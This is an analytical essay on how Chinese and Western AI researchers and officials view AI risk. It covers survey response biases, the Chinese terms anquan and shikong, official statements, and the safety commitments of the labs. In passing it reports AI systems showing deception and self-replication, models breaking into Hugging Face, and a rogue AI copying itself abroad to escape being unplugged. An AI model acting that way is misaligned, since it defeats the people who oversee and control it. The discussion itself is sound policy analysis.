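Differences in how people answer questions are a common reason why invariance fails. Some people favour the ends of a scale, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a study of 26 countries in which respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose middle answers and avoided extremes. Respondents in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse, and those in Japan had the strongest preference for middle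 answers of any country.

Findings on China conflict. Courtright and Pashupati, in *Lost in translation?*, report on a survey of 20,000 people in ten countries in which respondents in China, India and Russia were among the more inclined to give extreme answers, behind only those in Brazil and Mexico. Japanese respondents again leaned towards the middle. An "Asian" average could therefore combine opposite habits, and there is no safe basis for correcting Chinese answers in one direction.

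These habits may not matter much for averages. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* covers 5,162 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States, who answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often and the Americans chose the extremes more often, but the differences were small and generally did not change comparisons of average answers. Preliminary evidence from van de Vijver and van Hemert suggests that the tendency to agree also has a small but systematic effect.

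Even small differences in how people use a rating scale can change how countries rank. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, participants all rated the same short descriptions of imaginary characters, so national differences in the ratings mostly reflected how people used the scale. Correcting for those differences changed the countries' ranking. Surveys of AI researchers could use this method by asking everyone to rate the danger in the same few imaginary scenarios before asking about the real future.

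The 2019 survey of AI researchers allows a rough check for habits in how people use rating scales. Chinese graduates rated safe and aligned AI as more important than American graduates did, but rated preventing intrusive surveillance as less important. A general tendency to agree would have raised both ratings and a preference for the middle of the scale would have lowered both, so neither habit alone explains the pattern.

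Most research on answering habits concerns rating scales, and its findings may not apply to probability estimates. Older studies often found that East Asians were more overconfident than Westerners in judging probabilities. *Overconfidence Is Universal?* describes experiments with Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese and two Canadian groups in which overconfidence depended heavily on the context, so earlier national comparisons may be misleading. If a Chinese researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, there is no dependable way to correct that figure for national differences in overconfidence.

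The language of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. Harzing found that people choose more middle answers in English and more extreme ones in their native language. English questionnaires also made differences between countries look slightly smaller. The UCL survey was only in English, so it may understate national differences a little. Translating it would create other problems, because the Chinese word for safety also means security.

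Harzing's later work found that asking people to rank items eliminates these habits. Naming one main worry is a kind of ranking, so the habits would affect a comparison of Chinese and American answers to the UCL question less than they would affect a comparison of ratings.

### Where respondents live and who replies

Grouping researchers by where they earned their first degree can hide a difference between countries as well as create one. In the 2019 survey, at most a little over a third of those with first degrees from Asia were working there. If those who left now think as their Western colleagues do, a 12-point difference between researchers working in Asia and in the West would appear as only about four points between Asian graduates and everyone else. If they kept the views they formed as students, the survey would show nearly the whole difference.

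Non-response is harder to rule out. AI Impacts estimates that people with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Since the overall response rate was 15%, about seven in eight of them did not answer. Grace argues that correcting this imbalance would raise the overall estimate of risk, because Asian graduates gave higher numbers. That is true of the overall figure, but the regional gap depends on which Asian graduates replied, and the difference in response rates does not show that.

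A modest response bias would be enough to raise the median estimate among Asian graduates from 5% to 10%. Suppose 47% of them put the risk at 10% or more, and these people were 20% more likely to reply than the others. About 52% of respondents would then put the risk at 10% or more. The same bias in every region would largely cancel out when comparing regions, and the vague invitation makes a strong bias unlikely. But the incentives varied by country. The payment service could not send the $50 reward to some participants, and in some countries people could only have the money donated to charity.

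The UCL survey is more vulnerable to this kind of error. Its 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

### What it is safe to say

People surveyed in China may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Researchers test for this with list experiments. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who really agree with the sensitive statement.

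Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used this method in an online survey in China. On their four measures, support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower with this method than with direct questions.

Subtracting 25 points from every Chinese answer about AI would be wrong. A researcher who says that AI might escape human control is not criticising the government, whose own safety framework lists that risk. Self-censorship is much more likely to affect answers about trust in the Chinese government. In the 2019 survey, Chinese graduates rated their trust in it at 1.30 out of 3 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.14. If a quarter of the Chinese graduates completely distrusted the government but gave it the highest possible score, the group's true average would be about 0.55, still well above the American figure.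 Self-censorship also doesn't easily explain why Chinese graduates trusted Microsoft and OpenAI so much, since distrusting an American company carries little political risk in China.

Western researchers may also hold back their concerns for social reasons. Many of their colleagues attribute fears about AI to misunderstandings, so a worried researcher might expect to look naive. An anonymous questionnaire reduces this pressure, and a list experiment among AI researchers in both countries would measure it.

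### How large a gap would have to be

The rows below give rough estimates of how large a gap between countries these effects could produce in the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. Each row assumes that two regions hold identical beliefs and that the distortion affects only one of them.

| Source of a false gap | Assumption | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | About 510 Asian and 340 North American graduates answered the general question | Up to 7 |
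| Selective response | Worried people in one region were 20% to 50% more likely to reply | 5 to 10 |
| Different readings of the question | The regions differ as much as two of AI Impacts' wordings do | 4 to 10 |

If all the errors ran in the same direction, they would add up to 16 points under the milder assumptions and 27 under the harsher ones. These totals are judgments about what is plausible, not strict limits, and the errors are more likely to partly offset each other than to align perfectly. Errors alone could easily produce a gap of less than about 15 points, while a gap of more than 25 would probably reflect a real difference in belief.

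A convincing gap between regional medians would be roughly fourfold. About a quarter of all respondents put the risk at around 20% or more. For one region's median to reach 20%, half of its respondents would have to answer that high, 25 points more than in the whole sample. The observed medians of 10% and 5% are only twofold apart. They are compatible with a gap of 7 points, which chance alone could produce, and with one of 38 points, which none of these effects could plausibly explain. Anyone can check which is closer to the truth, because AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code for analysing the survey's data.

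The gap in forecasts of human-level AI is firmer because it appeared in three surveys, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a lasting regional difference in how people answer such questions would also produce the same gap each time. The difference in trust is the most robust of the three gaps. Chinese graduates rated the Chinese government 1.16 points higher than Americans did on a three-point scale, and even the severe self-censorship assumed above would remove only about 0.75 of that.

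## How AI risk is discussed in Chinese

The surveys reached few researchers who work in China, and the largest reached them only in English. Chinese scientists, company leaders and officials have said a lot about AI risk in Chinese. Their statements need more careful reading than survey answers, because the speakers choose their subject and know who is listening.

### Anquan and shikong

Anquan (安全), the main Chinese word for safety, also means security. Specialists writing in English tend to use "safety" for protection against systems going wrong and "security" for protection against attacks by people. Chinese writers can narrow anquan by adding another word, as in *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) or *guojia anquan* (national security). When they don't, readers have to work out from context what is in danger and from whom.

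Shikong (失控) means "loss of control" and is an ordinary word that people also use for a skidding car. A writer can use it without specifying whether a company has failed to contain a model during a test, a government cannot keep up with a technology, or humanity no longer decides its own future.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, used anquan in its political sense in a September 2026 essay, which the financial news site JRJ summarised in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes, AI-generated text and fake accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen considered this a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological anquan (政治安全、制度安全、意识形态安全). All three phrases refer to the security of the political system. The AI in this passage does what its users want, so a laboratory could address Chen's concern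 by filtering its model's output, without learning anything about whether the model could escape human control.

Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that criminals had used AI to break into water and power systems in several cities that year, seriously harming "the security of critical infrastructure" (关键基础设施安全). Here *anquan* (安全) means what English-speaking engineers call security, since people are attacking machines.

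Two sentences later, Qing Yuan writes that frontier AI models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this might even create "major safety risks that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险). Here anquan means what Western researchers mean by "safety" in "AI safety". The sentence does not contain the word shikong, so a search for that word in Party journals would miss one of their strongest warnings about loss of control.

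Technical rules mix these meanings too. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Under the standard, companies should be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard also lists content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main risks, and companies should suspend users who enter illegal prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully say that it spends heavily on anquan and mean only content filtering.

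Translators who always write "safety" therefore make Chinese officials seem to share Western worries more than they do, while those who always write "security" hide the warnings about extinction. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. This is a fair description of the subject as a whole, but it does not apply to a sentence about human survival.

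### Scientists who warn of extreme risk

Some Chinese scientists warned of catastrophe from AI years before *Qiushi* did. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a network security specialist often called the father of China's Great Firewall, wrote that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive", which he thought would lead to disaster for humanity. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. The same year Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a future superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans are not kind to other forms of life. Computer scientists at Peking University predicted in a paper that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default.

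Wasil and Durgin collected these statements by searching in Chinese for 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI. They found other search terms through the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized officials and academics whose institutions advise the government. They used a similar method for the United States, focusing on policymakers and on experts who had testified to them.

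They found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. The main differences lay elsewhere:

- The Chinese texts also treated politically forbidden content as a danger.
- On international cooperation, Chinese documents asked for a UN institution and for equal access to the technology. A US bill called for alliances with "like-minded countries".
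- American texts described the work of the new US AI Safety Institute. China had not yet announced plans for a formal institute of its own.

The last difference soon disappeared. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how some of China's leading AI thinkers later built their own safety institute.

Wasil and Durgin's comparison cannot show which country's researchers are more worried, because they looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks and found them in both countries. They write that only an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had raised existential risk. The speakers also hold different positions. The American quotations include testimony by Amodei, who runs a frontier laboratory, while the Chinese ones come from academics and official documents, and none come from the head of a Chinese frontier laboratory.

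The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the most demanding statements. In 2023 the participants called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. In 2024 they said that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The Chinese signers included Zhang Ya-Qin; Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI; and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua.

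The joint statement was a compromise, and its signers might not have chosen the same words on their own. But its spending target would have applied equally to Chinese and American companies, so the statement did not only criticize other countries' laboratories.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, comes from public policy rather than computer science. In July 2026, Xue discussed the dangers of AI and China's responsibility for governing it in an interview with *People's Daily*, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated into English. The institute is more specific about the danger in a report, writing that highly autonomous AI has already shown tendencies toward deception and self-replication, and that one of the key challenges is keeping it under human control without giving up its abilities. Xue may describe the danger differently.

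Researchers may also warn publicly about AI risk without having thought about it much. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows what three prominent scientists have said over the years. It finds their concerns broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, as if nobody had challenged them hard on the details. The same is probably true of many Western researchers, since many AI Impacts respondents had barely considered the subject.

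### Sceptics

Chinese sceptics tend to doubt the motives behind Western warnings more than the danger itself. An essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls AI risk assessment "strategic gamesmanship". It argues that talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American technology companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The essay treats governments' language with the same suspicion, arguing that Europe's emphasis on ethics plays to its experience as a regulator and that China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. The essay is therefore not really a defence of the official Chinese line, though its conclusion suits Chinese officials.

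Di Dongsheng, a political economist, doubts that the American pursuit of superintelligence will pay off. According to a summary introducing Di's *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst but is also gloomy about what AI may do to society and humanity, so it would be misleading to class Di as simply worried or unworried.

The wider public's doubt is simpler. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. That only works if people notice the problem before the AI has copied itself to computers abroad.

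### What the laboratories' leaders say

Leaders of Chinese laboratories speak more often about building AGI than about whether humanity would survive it. The best evidence on DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that the transcript shows Liang is devoted to building AGI. Liang did not expect the public to read his remarks, which makes them useful for judging his sincerity, but he may have emphasized his ambition because investors generally like it.

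Liang has since addressed safety in public. Xiao Qian (肖, 2026), a deputy director of the Tsinghua center, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that Liang and Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) had both recently spoken about AGI, stressing long-term development, safety evaluation (安全评估) and responsible deployment. Xiao took this as a sign that China was moving towards the same view of AI safety as the United States. The Chinese text is a translation of an article Xiao wrote for the American magazine *Foreign Policy* shortly before the two governments were due to hold talks. The article was therefore partly meant to persuade Americans that cooperation was possible.

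*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tang thinks recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation, but that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Anthropic's critics accuse Amodei of the same inconsistency. Tencent's chief AI scientist sounds less troubled and calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone furthest in describing what might follow AGI. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that in 2025 Wu predicted a superintelligence "capable of self-iteration and continuous evolution" and presented it as a way to cure diseases, find cleaner energy and travel between the stars. A Western safety researcher could use almost the same description of how it would improve itself to explain why superintelligence is dangerous. jacquesthibs has the impression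 that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, in which case Wu is an exception.

There is less evidence about Moonshot AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the company says its goal is AGI and globalisation, which doesn't show what risks it worries about. Chorzempa also thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A company with that attitude could believe AI is dangerous and still leave most of that work to others.

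Shanghai AI Laboratory researches extreme risks from AI. Its "AI-45° Law" is the principle that capability and safety should advance together, as they would along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The laboratory has also written a framework that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities.

Chinese researchers may also picture the route to AGI differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion driven by software alone. Researchers with first degrees from Asia nevertheless gave earlier dates for human-level AI in three surveys. Both findings could be true, because a person can expect AI to reach human level soon without expecting it to far surpass that level within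 a few months.

### Official language from July to September 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must "always remain under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (新华社, 2026) reports that Xi also called for timely measures to prevent shikong (loss of control) and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xi did not specify what human control would require. To illustrate China's progress, Xinhua cited the country's revised cybersecurity law and its rules on deepfakes and generative AI, which deal more with how people use AI than with preventing AI systems from resisting shutdown.

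Chinese officials had used this kind of language before. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, includes an official statement that calls on the world to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". But the subject became more concrete within days of Xi's speech, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

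Zhong Yan's commentary on the break-in, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), appeared on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July. It began by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. The commentary cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard shikong as a real risk, then blamed American policy for leaving too much to the market and criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

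In September two Chinese security bodies published lists of AI risks less than two weeks apart. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (钛媒体, 2026) reported the first, which came from Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The second was Chen's essay.

| Order | Cyberspace Administration, 1 September | Minister of state security, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built-in weaknesses that make AI output unreliable | Threats to political security |
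| 2 | Leaps in ability, with "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) | More powerful cyberattacks |
| 3 | New applications that bring new forms of risk | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse that damages social order and ethics | Monopolies that hold back other countries |
| 5 | Technological hegemony | Strain on social governance |
| 6 | | Changes in warfare |

Loss of control is second on the regulator's list but is not one of Chen's six headings. This may be partly because the ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the Party's rule.

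Chen's essay is also the main evidence for a well-known American account of the Chinese debate. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026) argues that Chinese officials weigh speed against control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order, rather than against safety, as Americans do. It places the security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control, and the planning and industry ministries, which are trying to spread AI through the economy as fast as possible, on the side of speed. SCSP accepts that some people in China work on frontier risks, including at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but judges that they have far less authority than either group. It also questions whose control Xi means when he speaks of "human control".

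SCSP is probably right about the balance of power. But it called Chen's essay the clearest evidence for its account, and the regulator's list from twelve days earlier would have given a different impression. The Cyberspace Administration also supervises TC260, which produced China's AI safety framework. The latest edition of that framework covers recursive self-improvement. The Cyberspace Administration is on the "control" side in both senses, because it enforces censorship and names extreme loss of control as a risk.

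### The reply to Amodei

On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay appeared, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about calls to slow the development of frontier AI. Wu and Cao (吴, 曹, 2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, attribute those calls to Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI (English wording from Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

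In Chinese, however, Guo's phrase was 散播各种威胁叙事, or "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which has no word for fear. The threat could be AI or China. Russian outlet Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026) confirms that the reporter had also asked about the supposed danger of Chinese AI to the United States. "Fearmongering" is a possible translation, but it hides the possible reference to China.

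Suspicion of American motives was already common. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Amodei's plan gave such critics something to cite, since it combined pacing with keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

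Those who rejected the plan did not necessarily reject the reasons for it. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Later that month, Xi repeated in Washington that humans must keep control of AI, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence".

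### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) had already found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

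Qing Yuan wrote that AI might develop unexpected goals during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), a term that is less definite than some translations suggest. English readers have taken it as "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Another term, 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), uses the ordinary Chinese word for a bomb going off. Yu (余, 2026) used *baozha* in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, an August column on the portal Sina, when explaining existential risk through the work of two Oxford institutes and the American essay "Situational Awareness". Qing Yuan may have chosen the softer term deliberately or simply preferred it. Either way, Qing Yuan's sentence almost certainly refers to catastrophic risk, since it mentions both goals at odds with human expectations and a threat to human survival.

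The warning is one sentence in a long essay, while the gap between rich and poor countries gets a full paragraph with World Bank figures. The remedies Qing Yuan proposed include safety red lines and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but also room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan recommended that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and did not ask anyone to slow down. This suggests that Qing Yuan did not think extinction was likely soon.

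Some readers treat the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. But the editors were evidently comfortable with its sentence about human survival. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished much of the first part as a separate article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and kept that sentence.

### Whether officials follow researchers or restrict them

Official language may reveal what Chinese researchers think, since researchers help to write it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second edition of the AI safety framework as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The timing is also consistent with this, because Fang, Zhang and Zeng gave their warnings between 2020 and 2023, well before *Qiushi* published anything so strong. A participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, writing for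 Tsinghua CISS, reported that many experts on both sides share similar concerns and that they discuss loss of control, among other topics.

Advisers are a small group. People who attend such talks or draft such frameworks are probably more worried than the average engineer at Alibaba, just as the American participants are probably more worried than the average engineer at Google. If so, the *Qiushi* essay is a good guide to the views of a few dozen influential people, but not to those of thousands of researchers.

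The other reading is that officials determine what researchers may say. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Companies have particular reason to be careful, since SCSP finds that they worry more about breaking rules on political content than about a future model crossing a dangerous threshold. Researchers who want grants or a role in policy might repeat "human control" because Xi said it, whatever they believe.

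Some subjects are clearly off limits, or nearly so. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, including one by Amodei. The coverage was often urgent and treated the warnings as credible, but it tended to leave out Communist Party control and the rivalry with the United States.

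This suggests that officials restrict discussion of who should control AI much more than discussion of whether AI could kill everyone. Chinese authors can publish predictions of disaster, as Fang did, or call existential risk a story that serves Silicon Valley, as the Tsinghua essay did. That freedom counts against the strong version of the second reading. A weaker version remains plausible, in which officials allow both opinions but make one more rewarding to express.

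Both processes could be at work, with a few senior scientists influencing officials and many others following the officials' lead. Some kinds of evidence would help distinguish the two processes.

Timing is one way to tell whether Chinese researchers' warnings about AI follow a political cue. A large archive of their articles and posts would show whether warnings grew steadily before Xi's July speech, in the researchers' own words, or jumped after it, in his. The speech is a poor test, though, because the Hugging Face break-in became public within days of it and could also have prompted warnings. The *Qiushi* essay in November is a better test. If researchers who had never mentioned human survival began to do so in the weeks after the essay, using its phrases, they were probably taking a cue.

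Comparing what the same people say in public and in private would be more direct. An anonymous survey in Chinese could include a list experiment, the method that revealed hidden opinions about the Chinese government. Its questions would have to describe the danger instead of using the word anquan, which means both safety and security, because a respondent who calls AI anquan very important may be thinking of hackers. If the anonymous answers matched the signed articles, readers could take the published warnings at face value.

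A third kind of evidence is willingness to make sacrifices. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders must really believe in climate change, because energy security alone would not explain why they are moving away from coal, which is abundant in China. The equivalent among AI researchers would be a prominent scientist arguing in Chinese that Chinese laboratories should delay a powerful model even if American ones do not. The 2023 demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety comes close, but it applied to every country at once and the signers did not have to pay for it.

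## What Chinese and Western laboratories have promised

Laboratories that promise to hold back dangerous models agree to give something up, which few signers of open letters have to do. Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, after working on it with METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none was Chinese.

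### The six parts of a framework

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about these policies for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called them "if-then commitments". If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company must already have certain protections in place. A complete promise of this kind has six parts:

1. The danger, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control.
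2. The threshold, meaning the level of ability at which a model would make that danger serious.
3. The test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. The safeguard that the company must then have, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft.
5. The condition for stopping, which applies when the safeguard is missing or too weak.
6. The person or body that decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough.

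A framework can look complete and still lack one of these. For example, a company whose framework names a threshold and a safeguard but no condition for stopping can miss its own deadline for building the safeguard and release the model anyway.

### One threshold worked through

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The danger is that a model might help people make weapons they could not make alone. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

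Anthropic's policy contains no fixed test for whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations would settle the question. It promises instead to publish its evidence in a "Risk Report" every three to six months.

Anthropic's experience with biology explains its reluctance. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

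Anthropic has therefore acted as if its models might have crossed the line. In May 2025, it launched Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and uses security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. It promises to keep these protections at least as strong in future, whatever its competitors do.

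Anthropic's promises to delay a model cover only "highly capable" systems. It defines these as systems that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or that would come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If the classifiers failed on a less capable model, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, but it has not promised one.

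Anthropic's chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that the company's model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

An outsider could check whether the classifiers work, but showing that a model had crossed a threshold expressed only in words would be much harder. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace such thresholds with numerical ones.

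### The Seoul pledge

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The text lets each company decide which dangers to cover and where to set its thresholds.

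Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic to the list.

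Comparing the twenty signers with METR's list of published frameworks shows who kept the central promise.

| Home country | Signed | Framework by December 2025 | Signers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
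| Canada | 1 | 1 | None |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |

If the eight companies that failed to publish a framework were a random selection from the twenty, the chance that they would include all three Chinese signers would be only about one in twenty. That suggests a real national difference, but three companies is a very small sample, and the main French signer also failed to publish one. Every American frontier laboratory that signed published a framework, since the two American companies without one are not frontier laboratories.

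Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its latest AI Safety Index. But the institute found that Zhipu was more open than its Chinese peers and had some arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing the risks of using its own models internally. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. There is less evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI, and neither had published a framework by the end of 2025.

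### The AI Industry Alliance pledge

MiniMax and 01.AI had made a similar promise in China before they signed the Seoul text. In December 2024 they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), along with Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot AI did not sign. The alliance is an industry group guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the research institute CAICT announced the pledge.

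The companies made six promises:

- to appoint a leader and a team responsible for AI safety, and to manage risk throughout development
- to have specialists attack each model in tests before releasing or updating it
- to protect training data and users' data
- to secure the hardware and software that models run on
- to tell the public what models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry
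- to study risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements"

Singer found that some sentences in the Chinese pledge were identical to sentences in the Seoul text, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the pledge directly. The Chinese pledge goes further on data and infrastructure and covers open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not address separately.

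However, the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of the Seoul commitments' threshold for intolerable risk. The companies promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines", which may or may not mean setting a threshold, and they never promise to withhold a model. A signer could run every test, discover that its model helps people make nerve agents, publish a warning and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge. Singer suggests that the omission was political, because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

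At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's version of an AI safety institute, convened a session that updated the December 2024 pledge. Signers of the new text also promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, say this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the original signed the update.

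AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may not mean much, because DeepSeek and other large companies reportedly disclosed the same month how they had carried out the first pledge.

The alliance came closest to a stopping rule in its March 2026 guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The alliance advised organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and to shut down any risk as soon as they found it. This advice was for users of a finished product and did not cover a developer's decision about whether to release one.

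### The Shanghai framework

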